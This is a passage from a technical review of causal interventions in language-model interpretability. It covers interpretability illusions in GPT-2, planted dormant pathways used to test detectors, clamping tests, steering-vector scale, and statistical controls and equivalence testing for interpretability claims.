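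This patch would pass both main controls. If the source is "vase lamp river coin vase" and the target is "lamp vase river coin vase", the output switches to "lamp". If the source is "coin lamp vase river vase", which has the same words but not the pair "vase lamp", x is −1 in both runs and nothing changes. If the patch can only change the logits of "lamp" and "river", the logit of "coin" stays the same too.

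### A direction in a layer that seemed uninvolved

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task where the model must supply the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

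They searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. They ran it on the hidden activations of that MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

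| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP shifts the output slightly toward the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, although "disconnected" is only approximate there because it means the part that three of the name-copying heads do not use.

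An MLP has many disconnected directions. The output matrix of this one turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions depend on where the layer is rather than on what it has learned. They expect to find one in almost any MLP between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream, because the MLP's activations will usually reflect the signal and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. It would be surprising if all these layers took part in the computation.

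They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answers to factual prompts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. This could explain an earlier finding that editing an MLP's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't appear to store it.

### Whether the result is an illusion

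Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". They think the directions just reflect how networks represent information. Natural inputs cause variation in many directions, including some that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part.

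They illustrate this with unit 3 of the small network. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that is perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder produces only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the one direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which restores the full effect in this network. A footnote in the reply says instead that rescaling would make the loss larger. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the halfway direction, because the network has only one output and every remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction keeps. So neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this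 network. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part does not prove a result false.

The more basic disagreement is about which parts of a model count as units. If we rotate the axes of the small network's hidden layer, the halfway direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues say the network can be read as computing x − x + x, with more than one copy of the input to choose from. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but their argument about GPT-2 assumes that attention heads and MLPs are separate units, and that strong signals which cancel almost exactly inside one MLP are unlikely to be widespread.

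Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything because their own studies have reached about 85% on other tasks. They add that a patch can halve the logit difference without mattering, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about ratios, but the names in this task started about 3.5 logits apart, so removing 46.7% of the difference is a shift of roughly 1.6 logits. Their objection to the factual experiment is harder to answer. Each direction came from a search on a single pair of facts, so it may only return one particular answer.

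The dispute matters mainly for claims about how the unpatched model finds the name, because an effect that depends on activity absent from ordinary runs is poor evidence for such claims. It hardly affects the claim that a direction can control the answer.

### Harmless and harmful departures

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions produce activations that a model would not produce by itself. They found that patching along an average difference, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS all moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

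Even a patch made entirely of natural values can do this. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius r, and a patch combines the horizontal coordinate of a point at the disc's right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top. The patched point is 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough patches of this kind, some will land outside the natural region if it has almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

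A departure is harmless to the later computation if that computation ignores it. Formally, adding v is harmless to a function ψ over a set of activations X if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

If ψ covers all the remaining layers, v never changes the output. However, v may still change what one of those layers computes before a later layer cancels the difference, so it can undermine a claim about that layer without affecting a claim about the output.

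Harmful departures either activate a hidden pathway that gives the answer the researchers expected, as in the small network, or change the model's behaviour in ways that the test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues reduced departures in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by adding a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. The penalty discourages every departure, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues don't settle how to recognise the harmful ones.

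### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Researchers do not normally know which successful interventions used the wrong route, so they cannot check whether a method for detecting wrong routes works. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building wrong routes into GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

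Each planted unit responds to one direction u in the input x of a later MLP:

activity = max(0, u · x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the models' answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the input past the threshold activates the unit, which then affects the output. They used four kinds of pathway:

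- new units that write directly to the output;
- extra input to one existing neuron;
- extra input to 64 existing neurons;
- extra input to 128 existing neurons, with each neuron kept inside its normal range so that only the combination is unusual.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions, with the pathways on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong route.

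Measuring how far the changed activation lies from natural ones was a poor way to find such successes. Liu and Chen scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. A third measure, which allows for how much the activations vary in each direction, sometimes did better but was inconsistent.

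### Clamping the later layers

The alternative that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and its lead in logits over the alternative.
3. Repeat the intervention while clamping each of those neurons to its normal range for that answer, layer by layer.
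4. Divide the lead lost through clamping by the typical lead on natural prompts.

Suppose the answer leads by 6 logits after the intervention and by 2 with the clamps, and the typical lead is 4. The score is (6 − 2) / 4 = 1, so activity outside the normal ranges added as much to the lead as the answer typically has in total. If that activity has no effect on later layers, the score is zero.

The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models and tasks. The last column is for a version that first projects the later activations onto the directions in which similar natural activations vary.

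| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes single neurons out of range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Keeps every neuron in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good scores in the first row are partly guaranteed, because clamping removes activity outside the normal range, which is what the first three kinds of pathway produce. The in-range pathways are a more informative test. On these, plain clamping scored no higher than 0.70 in the three larger models. Projection raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen, but on Qwen's pronoun task the score was still 0.48. Both versions can miss an unusual combination of normal values, like the point outside the disc.

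Searching for a direction makes wrong routes more likely, because gradient descent uses whatever changes the answer most easily. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the first three kinds of pathway, those pathways supplied most of the lead in 81% to 100% of the successes. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share in GPT-2 from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions carrying the genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes on this task used the first three kinds of pathway, even with the penalty.

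### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways. For ordinary patching, average-difference vectors and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 on any task in any model.

They also ran restricted searches that could not use the direction DAS found or the main direction of variation in the activations. None of the 2,232 restricted searches that succeeded in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so a restricted search can succeed without a hidden pathway.

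The results were different for Qwen2.5-7B, where restricted searches seldom succeeded but 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All of these high-scoring cases came from interventions at the final token, and patching the whole activation there produced none. The interventions pushed neurons that are active in ordinary runs outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these cases "candidates" because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. Later layers may also compensate for the clamps, which would make the scores too high.

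The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of wrong route, in which individual neurons leave their range. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a route through attention or earlier positions.

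### Testing what the next step does with an edit

Clamping can show that an intervention used abnormal activity, but a low score does not show that the intervention changed the hypothesised variable. Researchers can run a stronger test when they know what the model should do next with that variable. If the intervention changed the variable, the result of the next step should change in a way that depends on that step.

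Shih and colleagues carried out this test in the experiment with the hidden bit, which is part of a state that a Qwen model had learned to write down after every move. From any given state, each move either keeps the bit or flips it. If researchers change a stored 0 to 1, the model should write 1 after a move that keeps the bit and 0 after a move that flips it. An intervention that only pushed the output towards 1 would be wrong when the move flips the bit.

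The edits passed this test in 80% and 91% of cases in the two versions of the task, against about 2% for random edits. The two controls against a ready-made answer gave these results:

| Control | What would count against a state edit | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move swap: keep the edit and change the next move | The answer fits the other move equally well | Fits the actual move more often by 57 points | Fits the actual move more often by 68 points |
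| Conflicting continuation: insert a state from a run that went on to a different result | The model repeats the result from that run | 80% follow the current move, 20% the other run | 90% follow the current move, 10% the other run |

Training the model to write down its states was essential. When Shih and colleagues trained a model on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states, it stayed at chance when they edited the bit. The main result held in a Mistral model, with agreement of 93% and 94%. It also held when the Qwen model wrote its own list of states, though less strongly in the first version. The edited bit determined the final answer in 72% and 85% of the cases they scored.

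They also traced part of the route. In the first version, blocking a single attention connection from the edited bit to the next prediction removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. In the second version, blocking any single connection removed at most a quarter of the effect, and blocking four together removed 69%.

### Steering far beyond the natural scale

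The same study also tested a function vector, an ordinary steering vector made by averaging the output of selected attention heads over few-shot prompts. On the hidden-bit task, adding one produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the state edit. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that Shih and colleagues had edited to change the bit. The function vector may have reached the same state indirectly or used another representation, but it did not write directly to the representation they had found.

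They then tested function vectors on the shuffled few-shot prompts, using past-tense verbs in Qwen and Spanish translation in Llama. If the vector works by recreating the activation the model has when it reads the correct examples, then inserting that activation at the same layer should work too. The vector should also work when rescaled to the size of the natural change, which is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts.

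Neither did. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

| Intervention at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

At their working strengths, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answers by pushing the activations much further than the correct examples do. The models may still have an internal record of the task that is spread over several layers or positions, in which case replacing one activation would not be enough. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results are weak evidence of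 how common the pattern is.

In Llama, the function vector had an effect of 82%, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −32% and 9%, so the effect was specific to the function vector. In Qwen, the function vector had an effect of 54%. A random vector of equal length reached 18%, but three vectors built from other prompts or from another task reached 61% to 67%. Comparing only against random vectors of equal length would have made both function vectors look specific. Llama's also passes the stricter comparison, but its effect still depends on a displacement 26 times the natural one.

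Shih and colleagues also added function vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. If the vector had quickly set up a self-sustaining task state, the effect should have survived. Subtracting the vector early removed the effect. Much of it survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where comparison vectors of the same norm had also begun to change the answer.

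## Planning the controls, analysing them and wording the claim

Researchers should settle the claim, the controls and the thresholds before they look at the data they will use to test the claim. If they choose controls after seeing the results, they can usually find one that the intervention passes.

### The protocol

1. Write down the claim and the rival explanations that could produce the same result.
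2. Choose a control for each rival, one for which the claim and the rival predict different results.
3. Use separate data to fix the output measure, layer, token position, strength and smallest effect of interest.
4. Include a positive control.
5. Run every condition on the same items.
6. Report every condition, including the ones that failed.

For the repeated word pair, the claim might be that doubling the output of five heads raises the logit for "lamp" because those heads look up the word that followed "vase". The table lists the main rival explanations.

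| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention favours "lamp" in any prompt | Repeat it on "lamp vase river coin vase" | "Lamp" rises as much |
| It favours every word in the list | Read the logit of "coin" | "Coin" rises as much |
| It flattens or sharpens the distribution | Rescale the unmodified logits to the same entropy | The gap between "lamp" and "coin" changes as much |
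| Any disturbance this strong has the same effect | Amplify other heads until the off-target KL matches | "Lamp" rises as much |
| It activates a route the model does not normally use | Clamp later neurons to their normal ranges | Most of the lift disappears |

If researchers skip a control, the final claim has to leave that rival open.

### Choices to fix on separate data

Researchers who pick the layer where an intervention works best and report its effect on the same items will overestimate the effect. Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 multiple-choice questions into 202 for building the method, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the test. The analysis software allowed three planned runs on the test questions and then locked those questions. In one model, an effect that was reliably positive on the 298 questions was slightly negative on the test questions and indistinguishable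 from zero.

The smallest effect of interest needs a justification from outside the experiment. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can confirm an effect of exactly zero, so researchers have to say how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Its example is back pain, where patients feel "slightly better" only after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale.

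Logits have no such natural threshold, but researchers can base one on measurements of the unmodified model. If breaking the pair lowers the logit of "lamp" by 3, they might decide that a control lift below a tenth of that, or 0.3, is too small to matter. They should also compare this margin with the effect they expect, because a margin of 0.3 is reasonable for an expected lift of 1.4 but useless for one of 0.2.

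### What a positive control has to match

A positive control shows that the test could have detected an effect only if the control resembles the tested case in layer, position, output measure and effect size. Success in an easier setting is weak evidence that the test would detect an effect in the tested case. In Quirke's experiment, for example, a known task direction worked only when the prompt left the task open.

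Researchers can also plant effects of known size, as Luo and colleagues did. Adding small multiples of the unembedding vector of "lamp" would check the measurement and the statistics, but not whether the heads can look anything up. Researchers can check whether a method can find a mechanism by trying it on a model whose mechanism they know. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this and mentions InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits.

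### A worked analysis

Suppose researchers run the structured and rearranged prompts with 40 different sets of words, each with and without the intervention. The lift of the paired word averages 1.15 in the structured prompt and 0.25 in the rearranged one. Subtracting the rearranged lift from the structured lift for each set of words gives 40 specificity contrasts, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.6.

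Subtracting within each set keeps the benefit of using the same words twice. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* describes a study that matched 24 arthritis patients with 24 controls but lost the benefit of matching by analysing them as unrelated groups.

The interval for a mean is

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

With 40 items, the critical t value is 2.02 for a 95% interval and 1.68 for a 90% interval. The 95% interval for the contrast is 0.39 to 1.41, which is good evidence that the lift is larger when the pair is intact.

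The control's own lift is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Its 95% interval is −0.04 to 0.54, which includes zero, so the lift is not significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.09). But the data are also compatible with a control lift of 0.45, nearly 40% of the lift in the structured prompt, so they don't justify the claim that the intervention "had no effect" in the control prompt.

To show that the control lift is small, the researchers need an equivalence test. The common version in *Equivalence Tests* assumes an effect at least as large as the margin, and the researchers have to reject that assumption in both directions. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an effect passes at the 5% level if its whole 90% interval lies within the margin. The control's 90% interval is 0.01 to 0.49, so the researchers have not shown that its lift lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

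The experiment was too small for this purpose. With 40 items, even a control with no effect would pass only about a third of the time. About 80 items would raise that to 80%. But if the average stayed at 0.25, the researchers would need almost 900 items to show that it was below 0.3.

An effect can also be significant but small. With 4,000 items and the same standard deviation, a control lift of 0.05 would differ clearly from zero, but its 90% interval, 0.03 to 0.07, would be well within the margin.

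### Why two tests do not test the difference

A significant effect in the main condition and a non-significant one in the control do not show that the first effect is larger, though researchers often conclude that they do. Suppose the lift is 0.50 in the main condition and 0.30 in the control, each with a standard error of 0.20. The first is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.14). But the difference is 0.20, and if the two lifts vary independently, its 95% interval is about −0.37 to 0.77, which is compatible with a larger lift in the control.

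*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found that 79 made the error while 78 used the correct procedure. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found it just as common a decade later in neuroscience comparisons between the sexes. The remedy is to calculate the contrast for each item and test the average contrast, as in the worked analysis.

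### Shared templates, repeated tests and failed checks

The interval of 0.39 to 1.41 assumes 40 independent items. Suppose they come from eight templates with five sets of words each, and contrasts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean is then larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The researchers should average within each template and analyse the eight averages, which widens the 95% interval to about 0.01 to 1.79. Adding templates would narrow it much more than adding words to the same templates.

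Repeated testing raises the chance of a false finding. If researchers try 20 independent combinations of layer and strength and none has any effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Quirke used for the later experiments, limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k smallest as findings. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, proposes that statisticians develop such methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

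No correction for multiple comparisons is needed when the claim requires the intervention to beat every control, because each added control makes a false success less likely. But adding controls also lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. If three independent comparisons would each succeed 80% of the time, all three would succeed only 51% of the time.

Researchers should also decide in advance which failures invalidate a run. Quirke tested whether a direction could switch Qwen between addition and subtraction inside a longer sum, such as (a + b) × c. A run counted only if the model solved enough problems unaided, changing the prompt changed the answer, and some intervention strength affected the output without spoiling answers that should have stayed the same. Qwen met these conditions and gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such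 answers is 10.9%, below the 30% that Quirke chose in advance as a reference effect, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

The same experiment failed its checks in Llama before the intervention began, so Quirke counted that run as no evidence in either direction. Reporting it as a second negative result would have made the finding look more general than it was.

### When the choice of components is unstable

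Researchers often test heads chosen by an automated search, and that choice can depend on the sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied searches that score every connection between components by how much patching it changes the output, average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections with the highest averages. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

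They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Circuits varied less across new datasets and paraphrased prompts, with overlaps of 0.790 and 0.799 respectively.

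The search settings could matter even more. In a small Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 connections and another produced a circuit of 28, with only 3 connections in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so they were about equally good by this measure.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. The measure treats all connections alike, so a circuit could score below 0.8 and still have a stable core. Researchers can check this by counting how often each head they plan to test appears in the resampled circuits.

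Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a scoring method that gave equal or higher overlap between the circuits found on different samples. When they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, they found that GPT-2 Small used different circuits for different templates of the same grammar task. The circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no connections. An average over templates may therefore describe a circuit that the model uses for none of them, so researchers should report the contrast for each template and the overall mean.

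### A standard fixed in advance

Eftekharizadeh applied a complete evidence standard to the difficult question of whether the computation behind a model's explanation depends on which answer an expert is said to have chosen. In the experiment, adding a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer made three models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their choice.

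A direction in the activations predicted the named option very accurately. Eftekharizadeh removed the activation's component along that direction, or replaced it with the component from a run that named another option, and measured the change in the first word of the explanation on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The two controls were a random direction that followed the typical variation of the activations and a direction from the same fitting procedure with shuffled option labels.

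An intervention passed if it met three conditions:

- The 95% interval for its own effect excludes zero.
- The control's effect is less than half as large, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio.
- The 95% interval for the control's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The first condition comes first because the ratio is meaningless when the main effect is close to zero. The table shows each model's largest effect as a percentage of the effect of changing the expert's choice.

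| Model | Largest effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None detected | Failed the first condition |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01% | Detectable but negligible, and not specific |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Passed when replacing the value, but not when removing it |

Without the shuffled-label control, the Llama-3.2-3B result would have looked specific, because the tested direction beat the random one in all three runs. The one result that passed is less convincing because, although all the directions had the same length, the tested direction changed the activations about 3 times as much as the shuffled-label direction and about 12 times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh kept the verdict and reported this imbalance alongside it, which is better than changing the rule after seeing the result.

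The third condition could not distinguish the control from the tested direction in this experiment, because its margin of 0.10 was about 35 times the largest effect in any model. A control could match the tested direction exactly and still count as practically zero, so the ratio was the useful test. In the worked analysis, the control's share is 0.25/1.15, or 22%, and researchers would resample the items to estimate its upper bound.

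Eftekharizadeh's rule for failed controls is sound. If a control fails, dependence on the expert's choice is "not established" for that intervention, layer and strength. The explanation might still depend on the choice through a route the experiment did not test.

### Auditing, disclosure and cost

Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check such decisions. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, with guidelines that researchers can revise and a record of the evidence behind each claim. They have not yet tested whether researchers would use it.

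In their invented example, an auditor reviews a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The prompts and baselines are sound, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditor uses the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components that seemed important have no effect or the opposite effect. The example shows why researchers should publish enough data for others to recalculate the result. Changing the measure would not reveal every problem, though, because flattening can also improve a logit difference.

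In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant route. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the papers had one. They also found no such section in a closer audit of 10 papers, but they chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

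Researchers may object that it is too early for standards, or that standards would discourage new ideas. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim, and acknowledge that authors could fill in a checklist without thinking.

A more practical objection is that full controls take too much compute. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and a full set of controls compares each head with 40 size-matched perturbations on 40 items in two prompts. That takes about 3.3 million runs. Screening every head on the two prompts takes about 80,000 runs, and applying the full controls to the best five on new items adds about 16,500. Together, the two stages take about 3% as many runs as applying the full controls to every head.

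Researchers doing exploratory work should be free to skip the time-consuming controls, provided that they call their findings candidates and report how many components they screened. They have little reason to skip the wrong-target control, because each run already produces the logit of every word. The full set of controls becomes necessary when researchers state what a component does, or when someone plans to rely on that claim.

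### The wording that each result permits

The table uses the repeated word pair. Every statement applies only to the model, prompts, layer and strength in the experiment. "Contrast" means the lift in the structured prompt minus the lift in the rearranged one.

| Pattern of results | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| "Lamp" rises, with no control | The intervention raises the logit of "lamp" on these prompts |
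| "Lamp" rises, and the interval for the contrast includes both zero and effects that matter | The intervention raises "lamp", but it is unclear whether the pairing matters |
| "Lamp" rises, and the 90% interval for the contrast lies within the margin | The intervention raises "lamp" about equally with and without the pairing |
| The contrast is above zero, but the control lift may exceed the margin, as in the worked analysis | The lift is larger when "lamp" followed "vase" |
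| The contrast is above zero, and the control lift lies within the margin | The lift depends on the pairing, and any lift without it is smaller than the margin |
| The same, and wrong targets stay within the margin and size-matched perturbations do less | The intervention specifically raises the word that followed "vase" |
| All of these, and ablating the heads specifically harms the look-up and tests of the route find no abnormal activity | The evidence supports the claim that the model uses these heads to look up the word |
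| "Lamp" does not rise, a closely matched positive control works, and the interval excludes the smallest effect of interest | This intervention has no effect large enough to matter |
| "Lamp" does not rise, and the positive control fails or the interval is too wide | An effect is not established |
| A validity check fails | The run is not evidence for or against the claim |
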